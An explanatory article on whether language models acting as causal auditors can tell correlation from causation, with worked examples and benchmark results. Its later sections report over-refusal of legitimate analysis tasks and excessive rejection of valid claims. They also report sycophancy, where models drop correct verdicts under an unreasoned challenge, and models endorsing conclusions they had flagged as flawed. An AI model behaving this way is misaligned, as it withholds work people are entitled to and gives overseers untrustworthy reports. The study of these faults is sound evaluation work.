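# How reliably language models separate correlation from causation when auditing other systems

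## What a causal audit has to establish

A causal audit investigates why an AI system behaves as it does, such as why a prediction model errs, a software agent failed or a chatbot gave an odd answer. People now give this work to language models. An auditor model gets logs, tools and a question about another system, the target system, and writes a report. If the target system is an agent (a language model that works through a task in steps and calls tools), the report may well say something like "the search tool makes this agent fail".

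Whether that sentence is true depends on how one reads it, and each reading needs different evidence. The auditor may only have noticed that runs with the tool failed more often than runs without it. A developer will probably take the sentence to mean that removing the tool would reduce failures. Someone investigating a single failed run will take it to mean that this run would have succeeded without the tool.

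### Pearl's three levels

The standard vocabulary for separating correlation from causation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sets out a hierarchy with three levels and a notation for each.

The lowest level is association, which means that two things vary together in the data for whatever reason. For the search tool this is P(fail | tool), the failure rate among recorded runs that had the tool, and anyone with the log can compute it. The second level is intervention, written P(fail | do(tool)), which is the failure rate if somebody turned the tool on for every run, regardless of which runs would otherwise have had it. The highest level is counterfactuals, which concern a case that has already happened. For example, run 212 had the tool and failed, and the counterfactual question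 is how probable it is that the same run would have succeeded without it. Pearl writes this as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome y′.

All three can give different answers about the same population. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an invented hospital, described by a structural causal model, which is a set of equations stating how each variable arises from its direct causes and chance. Doctors there give a drug mostly to patients with a certain symptom, which only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients. But if everybody received the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. Of the untreated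 patients who died, about 2% would have lived if they had taken it.

The same work proves that such gaps occur in almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense of "almost all". Data from one level leave some questions at higher levels open, and collecting more data of the same kind does not answer them.

Software auditors can sometimes restore a recorded run and change one thing, whereas doctors cannot return a patient to an earlier state and try a different treatment. But an agent samples its words anew each time, and a website it visits may have changed, so even a careful re-run does not exactly reproduce the original case.

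### How a log misleads

Two variables in a log can vary together for several reasons, and how an analyst should treat a third variable depends on its causal relationship to the other two.

- A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables. Hard tasks make an agent search more and also make it fail more.
- In a *chain*, one variable acts on another through something in between. Search results fill up the text the agent has to keep track of, and the agent then loses the thread.
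- A *collider* is a common effect of two variables. If a monitor flags runs that either call an unusual tool or crash, then among flagged runs the unusual tools will seem to prevent crashes.
- *Selection* happens when the process that decides which cases get recorded depends on the things under study. A log that keeps only finished runs makes a tool that hangs look harmless.

Controlling for a confounder removes a false association. Controlling for a mediator, a variable in the middle of a causal chain, removes part of the real effect, and controlling for a collider creates an association where there was none.

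Selection bias is easy to miss because the excluded cases don't appear in the data. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents on this problem. The agent designs drones and sees the damage only on those that return. In the simulation, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone, so a broken antenna helps a drone survive. Most of the returning drones therefore have broken antennas, which could make strengthening the antenna look sensible to an agent that ignores the missing drones.

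### The search tool, worked through

Suppose the auditor has a log of 1,000 runs, half with the search tool and half without, and a label for each task's difficulty.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 5 of 100 fail (5%) | 160 of 400 fail (40%) | 165 of 500 fail (33%) |
| Without the tool | 40 of 400 fail (10%) | 50 of 100 fail (50%) | 90 of 500 fail (18%) |

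Overall, runs with the tool fail nearly twice as often as runs without it, but they fail less often within both the easy tasks and the hard tasks. This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association reverses when one splits the data by a third variable. It happens here because four-fifths of the runs with the tool were on hard tasks, compared with one-fifth of the runs without it, so the raw comparison is largely between hard tasks and easy ones.

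To estimate the effect of the tool itself, the analyst takes the failure rate within each difficulty group and weights it by that group's share of all runs:

P(fail | do(tool)) = Σ P(fail | tool, z) × P(z), summing over difficulty levels z.

Easy and hard tasks each make up half of the 1,000 runs, so the expected failure rate is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5% with the tool and 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30% without it. The tool therefore lowers the failure rate by 7.5 percentage points, and the auditor's sentence is false. The size of the benefit depends on the mix of tasks. The 500 runs that had the tool were mostly hard tasks, and 33% of them failed. The same method gives an expected failure rate of 42% for those runs without the tool, a difference of 9 points.

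This calculation rests on an assumption that the table cannot supply. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, states it as the "back-door" rule, which has two parts. Difficulty must not be an effect of the tool, and it must block every route by which something else could influence both tool use and failure. If the operators had also given the tool mainly to a weaker model, the second part would break, and adjusting for difficulty alone would give the wrong number. (Both groups must also contain runs of each kind, which they do here.)

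An auditor is more likely to overlook the first part, because it depends on how someone filled in a column. Suppose every number in the table stays the same, but a coin flip decided which runs got the tool, and the auditor labelled runs "hard" afterwards from the transcripts (the full records of each run), counting any run of more than forty steps as hard. In this case the tool is making short runs long, since 80% of runs with it are long, against 20% without. Because the tool causes failures by lengthening runs, the raw comparison is the right one, and the auditor's sentence is true because the tool does raise failures from 18% to 33%.

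According to Pearl, the intuition that an action can't help in every group and hurt overall is a theorem, provided the action doesn't change how the cases divide into groups. In the second story, the action does change that division. No statistical test on the three columns can distinguish the stories, because either causal structure can generate exactly this table.

Randomising whether the tool is available in each run would remove most of the trouble, because availability would be unrelated to difficulty, the choice of model, or anything nobody thought to record. The raw difference in failure rates would then estimate the average effect of having the tool available. If the earlier adjustment was right, the failure rates on an even mix of easy and hard tasks should be near 22.5% and 30%. If they differ from those figures by more than chance allows, the log was probably missing a common cause.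 The experiment would still not show why the tool helps or what would have happened in run 212.

### Reversals in real agent logs

Research on coding agents has produced a result similar to the invented table. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar et al., 2025) compared successful and failed runs and found that the failed ones were longer for every agent, by between 12.6% and 82.5% for two of them. A long run may therefore be a bad sign, but the comparison doesn't establish that operators should cut long runs short.

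Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 programming tasks. Among runs by the same agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones for all 19 agents, as earlier work had found. But among runs on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. Hard tasks produce both long runs and failures, which explains much of the first pattern. The second comparison is between different agents, and the better agents may take more steps, a problem they acknowledge in the paper. So an auditor can't cite either comparison as the effect of stopping a run early.

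Holding both the task and the agent fixed requires repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) used such data to examine programs that predict whether a run will fail. These programs are usually scored by AUROC, which here is the chance that the program ranks a failed run as riskier than a successful one. Guessing scores 0.5. In one example, an agent attempts two tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that ignores the runs and gives every attempt its task's failure rate scores 0.900 across all twenty runs, but exactly 0.500 within either task. On full benchmarks, a predictor of this kind reached 0.945 overall and stayed at 0.500 within task. A high overall score is therefore not enough, on its own, to establish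 that a monitor has detected anything going wrong in a run.

Better labelling takes little effort. For example, *EmailBench* (2026), a test of office agents, presents its comparisons between kinds of task as descriptive associations and warns that task category and available tools can confound them.

### When the right answer is to abstain

An effect is identifiable if one can compute it from the available data under the stated causal assumptions. The search tool's effect was identifiable in both stories above, by different formulas. It would not be identifiable if the data had no difficulty column and the assumptions did not cover how runs came to have the tool.

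For example, the tool lowers the failure rate by 7.5 percentage points in one of the two stories and raises it by 15 in the other. Without the column, both stories produce the same record of 165 failures in 500 runs with the tool and 90 in 500 without it, so no analysis of that record can determine which story is true.

The log doesn't show how the 500 runs without the tool would have gone with it. Anywhere from none to all of them might have failed, so the failure rate if every run had used the tool lies between 16.5% and 66.5%. By the same reasoning, the rate if none had used it lies between 9% and 59%. The tool's effect could therefore be anything from a cut of 42.5 percentage points to a rise of 57.5. A more precise estimate would need assumptions or evidence from outside the log.

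In this case, Pearl's formal procedure for causal questions declares the query non-identifiable and exits with failure. The equivalent for an auditor is to abstain, which means declining to give a causal answer because the evidence does not determine one. Ideally the auditor also notes what would determine it, which here is either the difficulty labels and an account of who got the tool, or assignment of the tool by coin flip. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests data-analysis agents on abstention. The correct answer is to abstain when the causal story leaves an effect unidentifiable. Abstaining when the effect is identifiable counts as an error, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything. Identifiability also has to be judged separately for each question about a dataset, because the same assumptions may determine the average effect of a treatment but not a counterfactual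 about particular cases.

### Three kinds of audit claim

Audit reports usually cover more than what happens when somebody changes one thing about the target system. They tend to blur three subjects: how the system responds when its input changes, what inside it or in its training produces that behaviour, and what is true of the world it models. Anyone deciding whether to accept a report has to know which of these each sentence is about.

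*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) retells a medical case from the 1990s that contains all of them. Researchers were training models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One system learned the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying.

The rule was correct as a description of the model, and checking it took no medical knowledge. One can read the rule, or change the asthma entry in a patient's record and see the prediction change. The model learned the rule from training data in which asthmatics with pneumonia died less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Evidence for that explanation comes from admission and treatment records, or from retraining the model on altered data. The rule was false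 and dangerous as a claim that asthma protects people with pneumonia, since asthmatics are at much higher risk without hospital care.

Caruana and colleagues are careful about this elsewhere in the same work. They could see in their newer model that it also lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They only suspected that earlier or more aggressive care explained this, and left the explanation to further investigation.

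The same three levels apply to claims about what goes on inside a language model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a researcher can predict refusal from the numbers the model computes at some layer, then information about refusal is present there, but an earlier layer may be driving both those numbers and the refusal. If replacing the numbers changes how often the model refuses, intervening at that layer has an effect under the tested conditions. This does not show that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result holds for new kinds of attack. Published research often skips these distinctions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) reports that none of ten papers examined on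 the inner workings of models had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. The results of a second check, on thirty papers with two human coders, were consistent with this.

An auditor using a standard tool can mistake a correlation in the world for something the model uses. Shapley values divide a prediction among the input features by revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the expected prediction. The correlation-based version fills in the unrevealed features with values that usually accompany the known ones in the data, while the interventional version breaks those correlations, as a do() intervention would. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a model to predict mortality and left body mass index out of it. The correlation-based version still gave body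 mass index credit, because body mass index varies with features the model did use, while the interventional version gave it none.

Which version is better depends on the claim. For rejected loan applicants who want to know what would change the bank's decision, the interventional ranking was far more useful, because changing the features it ranked highest lowered the model's predicted risk of default much faster. For finding which genes determine the response to a drug, the correlation-based ranking recovered more of the true causes. The researchers could check this only because they had simulated the drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew the true causes. With real patients, such a ranking only suggests genes to test in the laboratory. Philosophers of science discuss this general problem as "link uncertainty", a term that *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*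 (2022) takes up from earlier work. On this view, people can learn about the world from a model to the extent that they can assess how well it is connected to what it models, and that assessment needs evidence from outside the model.

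## Checking whether a model can reason from stated correlations

Before giving an auditor a log, one can run a simpler check of whether it draws the right causal conclusions when the statistics have already been done. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for this called Corr2Cause. Each question lists which variables correlate and which are independent, then asks whether a causal statement follows. The variables are only letters, so knowing about medicine or software doesn't help.

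### How Corr2Cause works

Jin and colleagues built their test from causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In this test, the arrows never form a loop. There are 6,325 such graphs with two to six variables, counting graphs that differ only in their variables' names as one. Each graph implies a list of independences. Two variables are independent if knowing one gives you no information about the other. They are independent *given* a third variable if their association disappears among cases where the third has the same value.

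Different graphs often imply the same list, so the 6,325 graphs fall into 2,376 groups, each with its own list. A question gives the model one group's list in words, along with a statement such as "A directly causes B". The correct answer is yes if the statement holds in every graph in the group, and no otherwise. The test assumes there are no hidden variables and that no independence arises from two effects cancelling out exactly.

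For example, suppose that A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A and B are independent. Arrows must join A to C and B to C, and no arrow joins A to B. The two arrows can point in four ways, but three of them would make A and B correlate through C: the chains A → C → B and B → C → A, and the fork A ← C → B. Since A and B are independent, both arrows must point into C, so "A directly causes C" follows.

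The causal conclusion follows only if no relevant variable is missing from the list. Let A be whether a run used the search tool, B whether a website was down, and C whether the run failed. If task difficulty affects both A and C, as in the earlier log, the same correlations and the same independence appear even when the tool does no harm. Corr2Cause rules this out by stating that the system is closed, but a real log comes with no such guarantee.

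Now suppose that all three pairs correlate, but A and C are independent given B. Three graphs fit: A → B → C, C → B → A and A ← B → C. (If both arrows pointed into B, A and C would be independent without conditioning on B.) These facts don't determine the direction of either arrow. "B directly causes C" is true in two of the three graphs, but the correct answer is still no because it isn't true in all three. An auditor would often know more than the puzzle states. If C is failure at the end of a run, it can't have caused anything earlier, which rules out C → B → A and leaves two graphs.

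Corr2Cause uses the label "no" both for claims that the data rule out and for claims that the data don't settle. In this second example, "A directly causes C" is false in all three graphs, while "A directly causes B" is true in one of them, yet both are labeled "no". An auditor should deny the claim about C but abstain on the claim about B.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

About 85% of the correct answers in the test set are "no", so a model that always answers "no" gets about 85% right without finding any valid claims. Researchers therefore report F1, which combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of valid claims it finds. Always answering "no" scores 0, flipping a coin scores 20.4, and a perfect model scores 100.

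The seventeen models that Jin and colleagues tested in 2023 performed close to chance. BART MNLI, a small model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, scored highest at 33.4, and GPT-4 scored 29.1. After training on Corr2Cause questions, the best model reached 94.7. Its score dropped to 55.5 when Jin and colleagues reworded the causal statements without changing their meaning, and to 67.9 when they instead renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X, so much of what it had learned was evidently specific to the original wording and variable names.

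Those results are now history. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, score far higher, and they do better still when they follow a procedure. The usual one is the PC algorithm, a standard method for finding causal graphs:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Remove the link between any two that are independent, either outright or given other variables.
3. Find pairs with no link between them that share a neighbour. Unless that neighbour was among the variables that made them independent, point both arrows into it.
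4. Point any remaining arrow that could go only one way without creating a loop or a new collider.
5. Check whether the causal statement holds however one points the arrows that are left.

*Structured Thinking Matters* (Sun, Nogueira and Silva, 2025) had Qwen3-32B draw up a graph of the stated correlations before answering. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) split the PC algorithm into four prompts, each using the previous one's output, and tested DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) asked for the finished graph in a fixed format that separates edges with a definite direction from those without one. The model then answered the question with its own graph available.

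| Model | Year | F1, single prompt | F1, in stages or graph first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 32.7 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| o3-mini | 2025 | 66.3 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2026 | 77.5 | 86.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 85.4 | 88.6 |

The single prompts already explained the PC algorithm, except for Qwen3-32B, so explaining it doesn't account for the gains in the other rows. An extra round of thinking doesn't account for them either. In one run, Qwen3.5-27B scored 73.0 with a single prompt and 86.4 when it wrote the graph first, but only 67.6 when it wrote a free-text analysis first. Sun and colleagues give an example in which the model wrote 47,000 characters of free text, lost one link and got the answer wrong. It got the same question right when it wrote down the graph. The improvement also held when variables were renamed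 (82.8) and when statements were reworded (84.2), changes that had made the trained models of 2023 fail.

The newest model in the 2026 work, a version of GPT-5.6, got about 91% of the questions right using the graph method. This understates its ability, because 64 of the 1,162 questions ended without an answer and were counted as wrong. It got about 96% of the others right. There is no F1 score for this model, so readers can't tell how many of its errors were missed claims and how many were false ones.

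Most of the remaining errors come from building the graph. In one full run, Qwen3.5-27B produced a well-formed graph for 81% of the questions, and 98% of those graphs implied the correct answer. Ordinary software can build the graph without error, and Sun and colleagues used such a program to check the model's work. An auditor that can run code should therefore use such a program too. Its own skill at this kind of deduction matters mainly for the conclusions it writes without running code.

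### Whether models infer or recite

A sceptic could accept these scores and still doubt that models reason about causes, because a model may only be repeating causal facts from its training text. Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots" in 2023, and Jin and colleagues take up the phrase. A model may state that smoking causes cancer because that claim appears often in its training text, but repeating familiar claims would not help it audit a new agent whose faults nobody has written about.

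Corr2Cause asks about abstract variables such as A and C, so a model can't score well by reciting known facts. But the questions have been public since 2023, and newer models may have trained on them. One experiment by Sun and colleagues is evidence against memorisation. In 192 cases, they hid the list of correlations from Qwen3.5-27B and gave it a different valid graph, chosen so that the right answer reversed. The model's answer reversed in 173 of them (90%).

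They also wrote new questions with seven variables, one more than Corr2Cause ever uses. Qwen3.5-27B scored 91.9 on these when it wrote the graph first, but only 28.4 with a single prompt, missing 82% of the valid claims. Familiarity with the original questions may have raised its single-prompt score on them, or free-text reasoning may fail more often as problems get longer. The pilot used 300 questions and one run, which is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

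Models can rely more on memorized text when questions are about real events. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) pairs questions about the same events that have opposite answers. In one pair, the first question is whether umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season, and the second is whether the monsoon season causes both. The researchers trained a model on one question from each pair and tested it on the other, so a model that relied on similar wording from training would answer incorrectly. Before training, the model got 53% to 63% right, depending on the type of causal structure. Training on answers alone barely helped. Training on answers with written reasoning steps raised the scores to between 69% and 89%, but putting irrelevant text before the steps then lowered them by 16 points on average.

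CausalFlip is weaker evidence for the parrot objection than it may seem. Wang and colleagues tested only Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, so we can infer little about the models people would use as auditors. The design also penalizes only one kind of recitation, copying from the paired training question, so a model could still answer the umbrella question from general knowledge.

*CausalityCheck* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models of various sizes on questions drawn from 2024 news stories and on several rewritten versions of those questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 99.8% of the original questions correctly. It scored 59.5% when it had to judge whether a proposed chain of causes was valid, where guessing would score about 50%. GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% and 56.0% on the same two tasks. Li and colleagues think the models did so well on the original questions because they had seen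 the news text in training. The low scores on causal chains are harder to interpret. Language models wrote the faulty chains, and although graduate students checked the items, some may be ambiguous, which could explain why so many different models scored near chance.

Li and colleagues also replaced a real name in each story with an invented word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 80.9% with invented names, compared with 65% to 70% on the versions with real ones, and 17 of the 18 models did best with invented names. If the models were only reciting, the invented names should have lowered their scores. Li and colleagues conclude that models rely on past experience when a name is familiar. That seems right, but the result also shows that models can work from the text when they have nothing to recall.

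The objection that models can only recite is therefore wrong as a general claim. It still has some force when the variables have familiar names, because a model's expectations about a "memory module" or a "safety filter" can compete with the evidence about this particular one. A reviewer can easily test for this by replacing the names in the evidence with neutral labels and asking again. If the verdict changes, the names influenced it.

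### When someone questions the verdict

In all these tests, the model answers once without being challenged. In an audit, the developer may object to a finding, or a reviewer may ask the auditor to think again. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,147 short cases for studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user, and related failures. Some cases describe sound evidence for a causal claim, such as a randomised trial, and others contain a trap, such as a confounder. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) uses 454 of these cases.

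Most models held firm when a user argued for a flawed claim, but a vaguer challenge did more harm. Chang told models something like "I suspect you are wrong, rethink", whether or not they were wrong, and offered no new evidence. GPT-5.2 abandoned 12.7% of its correct answers, GPT-4 Turbo 37.9% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 75.8%. High initial accuracy did not prevent this, as GPT-4 Turbo fell from 98% correct to 61.5%. GPT-3.5 improved from 61.8% to 87.2% because it changed all of its wrong answers and only a fifth of its right ones.

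A reversal after this kind of prompt is therefore poor evidence that the first verdict was wrong. A reviewer who doubts a finding would do better to give a specific reason, and then ask which piece of evidence changed the auditor's mind. (Pressure on a model that is still analysing data can do further harm, because it can change the analysis as well as the verdict.)

Chang also found models with the opposite fault, rejecting too many claims. In one part of the test, Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 96% of invalid claims but accepted only 40% of valid ones, while GPT-4 Turbo made no mistakes of either kind. There were just 50 valid claims, so Haiku's true acceptance rate could be from 26% to 55%, but even at 55%, an auditor would dismiss almost half of the real faults it saw. On counterfactual questions, GPT-5.2 answered that the case was underdetermined 92% of the time. It is unclear how many of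 those answers were mistakes, because Chang elsewhere classes only 15% of the model's answers as excessive hedging.

*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) uses the term "rung collapse" for answering a question about an intervention with evidence of an association. The name comes from picturing Pearl's three levels as a ladder. An auditor would make this mistake if it relied on the search tool's raw failure rates. Geng and colleagues measured how often models make it, using 1,360 cases in which a correlation makes a false claim about an intervention seem plausible. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted the claim in 17.3% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 3.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 1.5%. The right answer was always no, so a model that rejected every claim would have had a perfect score. This may have helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which accepted only 60% of the valid claims in Chang's test.

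Across 1,000 cases, five models recognised the flaw in a causal claim 77% to 91% of the time, but often endorsed the claim anyway. *CausalT5k* (Geng and colleagues) reports this in around 50% of all cases, and *RAudit* (Chang and Geng) in around 50% of the cases where a model detected the flaw. An audit report can therefore discuss confounding and still reach a conclusion that ignores it.

Having a second model review the reasoning is of limited help. In the RAudit procedure, a reviewing model checks whether the steps support the conclusion, without knowing the correct answer. This kind of critique led models to abandon correct answers far more often on causal questions (30.1%) than on mathematics (2.1%). On 51 causal cases, no model gave the right answer under any version of the procedure, because the reasoning was orderly and consistent but relied on the wrong causal explanation. A reviewer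 that checks only for consistency will approve a report with this kind of error.

These three works come from overlapping authors at Stanford and share many of their cases, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The figures that Chang gives for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under pressure appear in *CausalT5k* under the name Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is unclear which model was tested. Chang finished testing in January 2026, and newer models may well behave differently, but it is still worth testing the auditing model for these faults.

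### Using a score to choose an auditor

A good Corr2Cause score is evidence that a model can work out what follows from a correct and complete list of correlations. Even with such a list, about one in seven of the causal claims that Qwen3.5-27B accepted using the graph method did not follow, and it missed about one in seven of the claims that did.

An auditor isn't given a list of correlations, so it has to choose the variables and judge from a limited number of runs whether two of them are independent. Even if twenty runs show no association between a tool and failure, there may be one, and a deduction that assumes there isn't can get the direction of causation wrong. Tests that supply data tables examine how well a model judges independence from data. The auditor also has to consider unrecorded causes, which the Corr2Cause prompts rule out. Sun and colleagues say that their results don't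 establish better reasoning about interventions, counterfactuals or real-world causal claims.

A poor score is easier to act on, because a model that can't reason about four variables when the statistics are already done shouldn't be writing causal conclusions about a log unless software or a person checks the deductions. A short program can generate new questions, so whoever commissions an audit can also create a private set that no model has trained on. The questions could use the names of the target system's components, with some correct answers that contradict what those names suggest. Each question should offer three answers: the claim follows, the claim is false, or the evidence leaves it open. The tester should then challenge each of the model's answers without giving a reason, and count how many correct answers the model keeps.

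## Letting a model estimate effects from recorded data

An auditor with a log, like the 1,000 runs with and without the search tool, has to estimate from the log how much the tool changes the failure rate. Statisticians call this an observational analysis because nobody assigned the tool at random. Current models do some parts of this analysis well and others badly.

### The steps and the usual errors

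1. State the effect: what changes, which outcome counts, and for which runs. The search tool's benefit, for example, was larger among the runs that had it than across all runs. A common error is to estimate one effect and report it as another.
2. Decide whether the effect is identifiable. It is easy to take this for granted, because statistical software prints a number either way.
3. Choose what to adjust for. This depends on how each column came about, as with the difficulty labels in the search tool's log. Analysts go wrong by leaving out a common cause or by adjusting for every column in the log.
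4. Estimate the effect. Errors here come from treating a rough measurement as exact, or from extrapolating to kinds of run that the log doesn't contain.
5. Give the uncertainty. A standard interval covers only the luck of which runs ended up in the log, so it is too narrow if anything else is in doubt.

If the effect turns out not to be identifiable at step 2, the auditor should abstain instead of going on.

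An error at step 4 can undo a correct choice at step 3. Suppose another language model wrote the difficulty labels and a random fifth of them are wrong. Of the runs with the tool, 160 are now labeled "easy", but half of those are on hard tasks. Without the tool, 340 runs are labeled "easy", and only 20 of those are on hard tasks. The comparisons among "easy" runs and among "hard" runs are therefore both unfair again. The same formula now gives an expected failure rate of 30.2% with the tool and 21.2% without it.

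The analyst has adjusted for the right variable, yet the tool seems to raise failures by 9 points when it actually lowers them by 7.5. The usual 95% interval runs from a rise of about 3 points to a rise of about 15, so it excludes the true value. One remedy is to have a person check the labels on a sample of runs, so the auditor can estimate how often the labels are wrong and correct for it.

### Answering from the table or running code

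Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, built a test of such errors called CausalPitfalls. Its 15 challenges fall into six categories:

- confounding and selection
- experiments and effect sizes
- counterfactuals
- mediation
- working out the causal structure
- applying a result to a new setting

Each challenge has five simulated datasets of more than 500 rows. It also has five versions of its question, ranging from one that names the confounder to one that gives no hints.

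GPT-4o marked the answers against a hidden rubric. For Simpson's paradox, full marks require naming the confounder, getting the subgroup relationships right and stating that the overall figure misleads. A model can reach the right verdict and still lose points for leaving out the explanation, so a score of 40% means that it earned 40% of the available points, not that 40% of its conclusions were right. Three doctoral students in statistics also marked 150 answers, and their marks differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the maximum.

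The models answered once from the raw data in the prompt, and once after writing code to analyse it. With code, GPT-4.1's score rose from 25.2% to 37.3% overall, and from 17.3% to 47.1% on confounding and selection. The best model, o4-mini, rose only from 40.7% to 43.0% overall, but from 17.8% to 32.8% on the versions without hints. Some small models did worse with code. Mistral 7B fell from 14.4% to 7.7%, partly because its code often failed to run. When such models had one chance to fix their code, their scores returned to about what they had been without code.

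A model that can run code doesn't have to do arithmetic on hundreds of rows itself, but it still has to decide what to compute. o4-mini did worse at working out the causal structure with code (26.7%) than without it (37.0%).

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. Two of the failures are still worth checking for. One appeared when Du and colleagues gave models the same data about a drink named either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, regardless of what the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial under both names, even when the data showed harm.

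The other failure involved real data on research grants in the Netherlands. When asked whether the figures showed bias in favour of men, every model tested either attributed the raw differences to gender or explained them by Simpson's paradox. A proper analysis found no Simpson's paradox and no evidence of bias within any discipline. An auditor that compares failure rates across a dozen tools could similarly give a cause for differences that are due to chance, and this becomes more likely as it tries more analyses.

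### A test with hidden equations

CausalDS, the test by Leban and colleagues that scores abstention, covers the whole analysis and uses much newer models. For each scene, a program samples a structural causal model and generates data from it. A language model then invents variable names and a matching story, which is checked against the causal graph. The agent under test sees the story and the data but not the equations. Because the researchers know the equations, they know the true effect and whether the data determine it.

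Many scenes also have noisy measurements. In most rows, the data might give several rough indicators of a confounder instead of its true value. Between 4% and 15% of the rows also include the true value, so the agent can learn how the indicators relate to it. This is like having the unreliable difficulty labels along with a hand-checked sample.

Twelve models took each of two exams three times, with a sandbox for running code. The realistic exam has 100 tasks, in a mix based partly on published studies. The hard exam has 200 tasks, mostly about identifying and estimating effects from very noisy measurements.

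On the realistic exam, GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the binary tasks, those with a right-or-wrong answer. Ten of the other eleven models passed between about 67% and 81%. Most of the difference comes from abstention, as the table shows for eight of the models. The "abstention" columns cover questions about effects that aren't identifiable, plus questions about identifiable effects where the model abstained by mistake. The "answers" columns cover the remaining binary tasks.

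| Model | Realistic: answers right | Realistic: abstention right | Hard: answers right | Hard: abstention right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 95.8% | 77.9% | 99.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 82.5% | 52.1% | 87.1% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.0% | 48.0% | 85.1% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 72.5% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 96.4% | 45.8% | 81.8% | 67.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100.0% | 60.4% | 78.5% | 56.8% |
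| Kimi K3 | 96.3% | 34.4% | 86.1% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 59.2% | 87.7% | 48.3% |

A model can answer correctly and still misjudge when to abstain. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on every realistic question in the "answers" column, but it made the wrong decision about abstaining four times in ten. GPT-6 Astra almost never abstained on an identifiable effect, so its result doesn't come from abstaining too readily.

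The realistic exam has only 34 binary tasks, and the correct response to 16 of them is to abstain. The 95% intervals for the pass rates of GPT-6 Astra (84% to 99%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (65% to 91%) overlap. But GPT-6 Astra also leads on the hard exam, which has 56 tasks where the correct response is to abstain, so its advantage on this skill is probably real.

Claude Fable 5.1's realistic score understates its causal reasoning because the provider's safety system refused some tasks, and the test counts refusals as failures. For the hard exam, Leban and colleagues removed 67 of the 686 candidate scenes because they had triggered a refusal in a trial. Claude Fable 5.1 then passed 85.4% of the binary tasks, second only to GPT-6 Astra's 90.4%. The two exams also ask different questions, so refusals may not explain the whole change. Refusals still matter when choosing an auditor, because a model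 can't audit a log it refuses to analyse.

### The irrigation example

One CausalDS story is about farmers in a dry region. A subsidy encourages them to irrigate, but they do so only if their subsoil is permeable enough, which nobody has measured. Irrigation increases erosion by disturbing the topsoil, while permeable subsoil reduces it. The agent must say which variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating irrigation's average effect on erosion. It can list the variables, answer that adjustment won't work but another method will, or give the correct answer, which is that the effect isn't identifiable.

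Adjustment fails because the subsoil is an unrecorded common cause. One could try using the subsidy as an *instrument*, which is a variable that changes the treatment, affects the outcome in no other way and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. Suppose the subsidy meets these conditions, and a higher subsidy raises the share of farms that irrigate from 20% to 50% and average erosion by 0.6 tons per hectare. If no farm irrigates less because of the subsidy, the whole increase in erosion comes from the 30% of farms that started irrigating because of it. On those farms, irrigation adds an average of 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 tons per hectare.

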